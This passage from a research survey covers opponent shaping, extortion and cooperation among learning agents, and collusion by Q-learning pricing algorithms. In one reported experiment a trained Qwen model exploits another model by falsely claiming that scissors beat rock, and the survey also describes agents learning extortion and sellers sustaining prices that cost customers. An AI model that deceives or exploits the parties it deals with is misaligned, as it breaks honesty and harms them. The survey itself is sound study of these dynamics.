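Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where two agents on a grid earn 1 point for any coin they take, but lose 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of their colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's strategy from its moves. If each agent collects equally many coins, these rates yield roughly 0.6 and 0.2 points per coin, compared with zero when agents ignore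 colour.

Basic LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters and payoffs. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found that two LOLA agents cooperated when each predicted a few of the other's updates, but earned little when each predicted many. The far-sighted agents did badly because each was trying to exploit the other, not because they had become constant defectors. When Meulemans and colleagues fixed one far-sighted agent's strategy and trained a new ordinary learner against it, the learner cooperated on terms that favored the fixed agent.

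### From extortion to cooperation

Later methods let the agent learn from experience how its partners respond to it. M-FOS (2022) treats each of the partner's updates as one step in a longer game and learns which strategy to play at each step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so LOLA does not protect an agent against every more sophisticated learner.

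Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a method that gives an agent a memory spanning many games, during which its partner updates several times. The agent itself updates only after the whole series, so its reward includes the effects of its early moves on the partner's later behaviour.

If the partner learns from a batch of B games, one action changes the partner's update by only about 1/B, but that change affects all B of the games that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the average later reward across the batch and adds up the contributions of all the actions. It also multiplies the current game's reward by 1/B, because otherwise immediate gains would outweigh the effect on the partner's learning. With the same network, the M-FOS rule gave too much weight to the current game, and the agents ended up defecting.

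Against ordinary learners, COALA-PG agents learned extortion. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the gain. In the donation game above, an agent with p = 0.6 and q = 0 earns 1.4 per round from a partner that always cooperates, while the partner earns 0.2. The partner would earn nothing by defecting, so it still does better by cooperating.

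When two extortionate agents played each other, they became cooperative. A partner with p = 0.6 and q = 0 meets the condition for making cooperation profitable, so each agent gains by cooperating more.

However, the agents had to learn extortion first. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also included ordinary learners came to cooperate, even when the agents started as constant defectors. In a mixed group, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because a constant defector can gain by switching to a strategy that teaches the ordinary learners to cooperate.

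Slow learners helped Wolfe and Plotkin's populations by preserving reciprocity, whereas slow updating helps COALA-PG agents by letting them observe how faster learners react.

Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sequential dilemma where two agents harvest apples that grow faster if someone cleans a river. COALA-PG agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning, but divided the work more fairly with one another.

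### Working out who the partner is

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports cooperation between agents that had no special rule for shaping. The agents were neural networks that remembered all earlier moves in a 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, which remembered only one round and cooperated with random probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they were facing.

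To do well, the agents had to infer their partner's strategy from its moves and adapt during the game without changing their network's parameters, an ability called in-context learning. They came to cooperate with one another, whether trained with a standard actor-critic algorithm or with a new method that predicts how the game will continue.

Two changes led to mutual defection instead. One was removing the fixed strategies, which left the agents with little reason to learn to adapt. The other was telling agents what they were facing, including the exact strategy of a fixed partner. They could then learn a separate reply to each kind of partner and had no need to work anything out during the game. Cooperation collapsed even though the agents' networks and memory were unchanged.

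Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained agents only against the fixed strategies, and these agents learned to adapt within a game. They then trained a new agent against a frozen copy of one of them. The new agent learned to extort the copy, because an agent that responds to incentives can be led into unfair cooperation. Finally, two extortionate agents learned to cooperate when trained together. With the actor-critic algorithm, this last stage was unstable, and some pairs later returned to defection.

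### What newer methods need to know

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find a learning rule instead of deriving one by hand. After each match, their method, DUOS, updates the agent's strategy using the agent's own payoff table and the moves and rewards it has observed. They trained the rule to maximise an agent's reward over 100 matches against copies of itself, ordinary learners, and partners that nearly always cooperated or defected.

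When a DUOS agent played the prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues had the agent play its final strategy from the first match on, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the agent changed its strategy over time. Two DUOS agents playing each other cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

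Another recent method, Advantage Alignment, is cheap enough for language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. If A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the agent and its partner, the method replaces the agent's advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ[γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]A₂(t)

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that cooperating now costs the agent 1 and benefits its partner by 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the only earlier advantage was +1, from the round before, the adjusted value is −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62, and the agent learns to cooperate. If that earlier advantage was −1, the value is −2.62, and it learns to defect. The formula thus builds reciprocity into the update. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents.

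*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence the partner's beliefs instead of its parameters. The method improved behaviour in some controlled games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended on the quality of the agent's value estimates.

| Method | What it needs or assumes about the partner | Evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters (or a model of them) and payoffs; an ordinary learner | M-FOS outperforms it |
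| COALA-PG | A learning rule that stays the same during training; no access to parameters | A version trained only for shaping came last of nine in the tournament by Lee and colleagues |
| In-context inference | Varied partners during training; no access to parameters | A new learner extorted a frozen agent trained only on fixed strategies |
| DUOS | Its moves; training includes exact values for the agent's strategies | Lost six of eight pairings in the prisoner's dilemma, but had the highest average score |
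| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages during training; choices follow the Boltzmann rule | Greedy agents gain a small edge over it |

An agent that loses a pairing has not necessarily made a poor choice. In the standard game, an agent that beats its partner by 2.1 to 1.3 earns less than one that ties at 3.

### Language models trained in the game

Language models learn from human writing before they play any game, so they might start with cooperative habits. Reinforcement learning can remove those habits. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with an ordinary policy-gradient method in three repeated dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially earned more than they would have from mutual defection, but training led them to defect. In the other two games, which involved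 dividing items, they learned to claim everything.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that pairs of a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, learned mutual defection. They then turned one model in each pair into a shaper, which received a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after its partner had updated several times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its partner into exploitable behaviour. In games where the players' interests were more closely aligned, it led both models to better outcomes.

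Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment. Two copies earned 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 when only the method's extra term was removed. In the other games, the models mostly cooperated with each other and resisted greedy partners. However, two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and Olmo 3, a model from another family, failed to train properly in all three attempts.

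In the most complex of these games, two players divide coins after exchanging messages. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much. Piche and colleagues trained the Qwen model to maximise its own reward against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning. Qwen learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. But when Qwen trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate.

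The larger model's size did not protect it, but only the smaller model could adapt its strategy during training, so this was not a fair test of whether size helps.

### Language models that only receive a prompt

A prompted model can adapt to what happens during a conversation, but its parameters do not change. If it defects, it has not learned to do so from rewards in that game.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without a separate reasoning step. Defection is the dominant choice in the prisoner's dilemma. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models in a public goods game. The studies used different games and different generations of models, so it remains unclear whether reasoning itself reduces cooperation.

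Repetition can help prompted models cooperate. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that two models, Qwen3 and Phi4, kept cooperating when repeated play was combined with competition between groups. But Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners changed. Changing partners increased cooperation among the gradient learners of McAvoy and colleagues, which carried what they learned from one partner to the next. A prompted model may carry over less, depending on what its prompt includes about earlier games. Tewolde and colleagues found that binding contracts and third-party mediators were the most effective ways to make prompted models cooperate.

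Prompted language models can also adapt quickly to a partner. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested models against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models scored about as well as the best of these strategies and detected a change of strategy within a few rounds. According to Weis and colleagues, this kind of adaptation also makes an agent vulnerable to extortion, so a model that responds well to fixed strategies might still do badly against a partner trained to exploit it.

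### Rewarding cooperation directly

A designer can avoid the need for foresight by changing what agents try to maximise. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times its partner's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator gives 3 + 3w, while defecting gives 5. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5w, while defecting gives 1 + w. Cooperation is therefore better in both cases if w is above two thirds, so even a learner without memory would learn to cooperate.

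An agent trained on the sum of both players' rewards (w = 1) cooperates whatever its partner does, which leaves it open to exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained such agents in the coin-splitting game. When two of them played each other, each earned 49.9 per round, nearly the maximum. Against a greedy agent, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agent earned 50.6. An Advantage Alignment agent earned 26.2 when playing a greedy agent, which earned 30.0, but it earned only 41.6 when playing a copy of itself.

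A reward can also depend on whether cooperation succeeds. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied households that choose when to run appliances. In one example, two households that use power at the same preferred time pay $500 each. If one moves to a cheaper period, its cost rises to $550, including the inconvenience, and the other's falls to $250. Taking turns would reduce each household's average cost to $400, but neither gains by moving once on its own.

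In Perera and colleagues' models, an artificial agent received a bonus only if it had cooperated and both its own cost and the population's cost were below average. The cost requirements withhold the bonus when others take advantage of the agent. The bonus made turn-taking more likely, and households that adopted such an agent were not systematically worse off. In some cases, however, households without one benefited more than those with one.

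### Whether foresight, memory or size made the difference

The strongest evidence for foresight comes from experiments that changed only the learning rule. The effect of memory is harder to isolate, because agents with longer memories usually also had different goals or training partners.

| Study | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Size, but it increased defection in one game and cooperation in the other |
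| Foerster and colleagues | Foresight: both kinds of learner had the same one-round memory |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Foresight combined with a mix of partners; predicting too many updates reduced cooperation between LOLA agents |
| Weis and colleagues | Varied, unidentified partners; the agents that defected had the same memory |
| Lee and colleagues | A rule trained for long-run reward, though no test isolated foresight from memory |
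| Piche and colleagues | The reciprocity term in the update, which stands in for foresight |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Foresight and memory together, since the shaper had more of both |

The experiments with prompted models do not isolate the effect of model size, memory or learning rule. To measure the effect of size, researchers could train small and large versions of one language model in the same dilemma, with the same memory and learning rule. Leibo and colleagues' results suggest using at least two games, one where cooperation is harder to learn than defection and one where it is easier.

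## Learned cooperation between pricing algorithms

Sellers who keep their prices high together are cooperating at their customers' expense, which economists call collusion. In simulations, Q-learning sellers can reach high prices without communicating. Researchers disagree about whether these sellers have learned to punish price cuts or have not learned how much they could gain by undercutting each other.

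### Price competition as a prisoner's dilemma

The dilemma is easiest to see in a market with only two prices, such as the one in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each can charge the competitive price of 1.47 or the monopoly price of 1.93, and their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.93. The table shows their profits per round, with the row seller's first.

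| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Charging the high price is the cooperative move. If both sellers charge it, each earns 51% more than under competition. Customers pay 31% more, and the share of potential customers who buy anything falls from 94% to 73%.

A seller gains only 0.030 by undercutting a cooperative rival but loses 0.115 from one round of mutual competition. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore last at any discount factor γ above 0.27 if the sellers don't explore.

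In many countries, competition law prohibits sellers from explicitly agreeing to keep prices high, but not from keeping them high by watching and responding to each other, as Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*.

### Q-learning sellers

The best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), had two Q-learners choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller remembered both prices from the previous round, so it had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values to learn. The discount factor was 0.95.

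The sellers began by choosing prices at random. Their exploration rate then fell according to

ε = exp(−βt)

where t is the number of rounds played and β sets how fast exploration fades. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate α, with 1,000 pairs of sellers for each. They treated learning as finished when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

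They measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers had closed. This "profit gain" is 0% under competition and 100% under full collusion. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings they tried. In the setting they examined most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), it averaged 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition.

The sellers needed both memory and patience to keep prices high. Without memory of past prices, they earned little more than competitive profits. When they were less patient (γ = 0.35), the profit gain was only 16%, and most of that could have come from rounding, since they could not choose the exact competitive price. Both results are what one would expect if high prices depended on punishment.

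More competition reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and many price cuts went largely unpunished.

### What happened after a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round after learning had finished. They chose the price that would earn that seller the most against the rival's current price, then let both sellers return to their learned strategies.

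In the round after one seller cut its price, both sellers charged low prices on average, and then they gradually raised them. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. In most cases, both sellers were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it in more than 95% of cases.

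After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the forced price. If they were merely drifting back to their usual prices, we would not expect them to cut further first.

The response resembles win-stay, lose-shift, although these sellers raised their prices more gradually. Calvano and colleagues never observed the less forgiving grim trigger.

### High prices without punishment

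Sellers can also charge high prices because they have learned too little. Abada and Lambin (2023) studied algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to batteries. The algorithms quickly reached what looked like collusion, but Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. If sellers stop exploring too early, they may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Abada and Lambin also show that a regulator may be able to prevent the high prices by intervening while the algorithms are still learning.

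Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute high prices to the way learners update their estimates. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices in that study became competitive when sellers also took into account what prices they had not chosen would have earned. This fits the earlier finding that spontaneous coupling between memoryless learners ends when they update their estimates for both actions.

However, Carissimo and colleagues list the sellers in one of these studies as memoryless, so those sellers could not have punished each other. The result shows that high prices do not require punishment, but not that the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiment kept prices high without it. Those sellers priced almost competitively when they had no memory.

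### Telling punishment from poor learning

The forced price cut is a weaker test than it seems, because it can produce the same pattern of low prices and recovery when the strategies are not an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues give an example in the two-price market. Each seller charges the low price only after a round in which the first seller alone did so. If the first seller cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one.

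But if the second seller cuts its price, the first keeps charging the high price. The second could therefore undercut the first in every round without ever being worse off. In this example, forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would reveal the difference.

A more general test is to hold one seller's strategy fixed and calculate the other's best reply, which Calvano and colleagues did for both sellers. In about half of the runs in their main setting, each seller was playing a best reply at the prices it actually encountered. The average profit gain in those runs was 85%. At such high prices, a seller could earn more in the current round by undercutting. Undercutting was a mistake in these runs only because of how the rival would respond later, so the high prices did depend on deterrence.

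In the other half, at least one seller could have done better, though usually only slightly. The average profit gain in these runs was about 84%, almost the same as in the first half. It is therefore hard to tell from prices alone whether the sellers have learned an equilibrium.

The two-price market gives more support to the sceptics. With α = 0.15, γ = 0.95 and β = 0.0001, den Boer and colleagues found that 41% of pairs ended at win-stay, lose-shift, 2% at grim trigger and 4% at always-defect. The other 53% ended at strategies that did not form an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price in about 75% of rounds, so at least two fifths of those rounds came from pairs that had not learned a collusive equilibrium.

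### Whether exploration stops too early

Den Boer and colleagues' results for different values of β show that collusive strategies become more common when the algorithms explore for longer. This suggests that too little exploration is not the only cause of high prices, because longer exploration should then make them less common. The middle column gives how long exploration takes to fall far enough for win-stay, lose-shift to become an equilibrium.

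| Speed at which exploration fades, β | Rounds until win-stay, lose-shift can last | Pairs ending at win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern with 15 prices. Best replies were more common when exploration faded more slowly. The profit gain tended to be highest when sellers explored extensively and learned slowly, although exploring too much or learning too slowly reduced it. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the objection.

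But exploration eventually faded in all these runs. Exploration may help sellers find a collusive strategy, but continued exploration may then destroy it. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found substantially less collusion when they held the exploration rate at 10%.

Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without random exploration. When Calvano and colleagues set all the initial Q-values high and switched random exploration off, the sellers colluded almost perfectly. These optimistic starting values were enough to make the learners try other actions, as in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues.

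### Cooperation under constant exploration

A seller that stops exploring cannot easily adapt when demand changes, so algorithms in real markets may never stop. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore studied learners that always explore, and found that cooperation can still be the usual outcome. They also found that whether win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than always-defect depends heavily on the payoffs.

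In the two-price market above, the boundary predicts that always-defect is more stable at every discount factor, which fits the low level of collusion under constant exploration. The prediction changes if the high price is lower. The second row below uses the same demand and costs but replaces the monopoly price with 1.70.

| High price | T | R | P | S | Win-stay, lose-shift is more stable at ε = 0.1 if γ exceeds |
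|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 0.368 | 0.338 | 0.223 | 0.118 | 1 (impossible) |
| 1.70 | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.69 |

A seller that charges 1.93 while its rival charges the competitive price loses 0.105 in profit, almost as much as the 0.115 that each seller gains when both charge 1.93. This makes it hard for the two sellers to start cooperating. At a price of 1.70, the loss is only 0.038, while the gain from cooperation is still 0.081.

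Sellers that never stop exploring might therefore sustain moderately high prices but not monopoly prices. This is only a prediction for a market with two prices. With more prices to choose from, a seller could undercut its rival more profitably, which would make cooperation harder to sustain. A good first test would be to simulate sellers that choose between prices of 1.47 and 1.70.

### How long learning takes

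Learning took an average of 850,000 rounds at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 590 days to learn, and one that changed it daily would need more than 2,300 years. But profits began to rise well before learning finished.

Firms could train their algorithms in a simulated market first, but much of what an algorithm learns is specific to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals and switched exploration off, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues object that an algorithm can learn how real customers respond to prices only in the real market, not in a simulation.

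They also argue that the eventual profits come too late to matter. At γ = 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to its discounted total. In those first 165 rounds, the sellers choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive profits, but only because most of the available prices are above the competitive level. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, sellers choosing at random would earn about 22% less than competitive profits.

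The 165-round limit, however, comes from the algorithm's discount factor, which need not match the firm's. Den Boer and colleagues note that a firm facing 3.7% annual interest and changing prices daily would have a discount factor of about 0.9999. Such a firm could run an algorithm with γ = 0.95 and still value profits beyond that limit. Raising the algorithm's γ would not solve the problem, because collusive equilibria disappeared in the two-price simulations as γ approached 1. In any case, few firms could wait for hundreds of thousands of price changes.

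### Whether a firm would choose such an algorithm

Two Q-learning sellers may do well together, but each firm might earn more with a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues paired Q-learning with Exp3, a standard method that keeps a score for each price and chooses higher-scoring prices more often. Exp3 keeps no record of the rival's prices. The table gives each firm's discounted profit gain at γ = 0.9999, with the row firm's gain first.

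| | Other uses Q-learning | Other uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 49%, 49% | 26%, 62% |
| **Exp3** | 62%, 26% | 37%, 37% |

The choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3.

This result mainly shows that Q-learning loses profit while it is still exploring. At this discount factor, almost all the discounted profit comes from the first 84,516 rounds, when the Q-learner still explores at least 71% of the time. Exp3 therefore gains mostly from facing a rival that often prices at random. The comparison does not show how Exp3 would do against a seller that had already learned to punish price cuts.

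Carissimo and colleagues asked which settings two firms would choose if both had to use Q-learning. Each firm could choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, which gave a million possible pairs of settings. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and averaged profits over the whole run to include any profit lost to exploration.

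Only one pair of settings left neither firm able to gain by changing its own. In that pair, both firms used α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, and their prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The most profitable combinations usually paired a patient seller that learned fast and explored often with a short-sighted one that learned more slowly, explored less and earned more. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require the firms' designers to coordinate their settings, and that regulators should treat such coordination as explicit collusion.

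That conclusion may depend on the learners studied. Each seller saw only its rival's last price and not its own, so it could not learn a strategy like win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on both. The paper also argues that firms would not choose fading exploration, but it compared only settings with constant exploration. Letting firms choose how fast exploration fades would test that claim. Firms might also choose differently if they cared mostly about profits after learning.

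The published version of *Artificial Collusion* reaches a similar conclusion. Sellers in the original experiment start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, which suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to reproduce this setup. The paper advises competition agencies not to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms yet, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or program them to collude. Meylahn and Schäfer likewise say that frequent cooperation between their learners does not yet amount to algorithmic collusion, because one would also have to show that firms have a reason to use those learners.

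### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing spread after 2017. As Bertrand and colleagues report, adopting the software raised profit margins only when several competing stations used it. This suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, because software that only helped stations predict demand or cut costs would probably have raised margins even for a station that adopted it alone.

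The evidence from the stations does not show why margins rose. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, but it could also have followed a programmed rule to match them quickly, which would make undercutting less profitable without any learning. Stations using the same software supplier might also have had similar settings. Even if the algorithms did learn, the higher margins could come from either punishment or poor estimates of how profitable each price would be. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits were almost the same whether or not the sellers had reached an equilibrium.

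Investigators would need access to the software to distinguish these explanations. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated version of the market. The authorities could then force each seller to cut its price, calculate best replies and check whether high prices survive continued exploration. They could do none of this with data on margins alone.

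As a simpler remedy, some legal scholars have proposed banning algorithms that base their prices on rivals' past prices. This would prevent the algorithms from learning to punish rivals, but memoryless learners could still reach high prices through spontaneous coupling.
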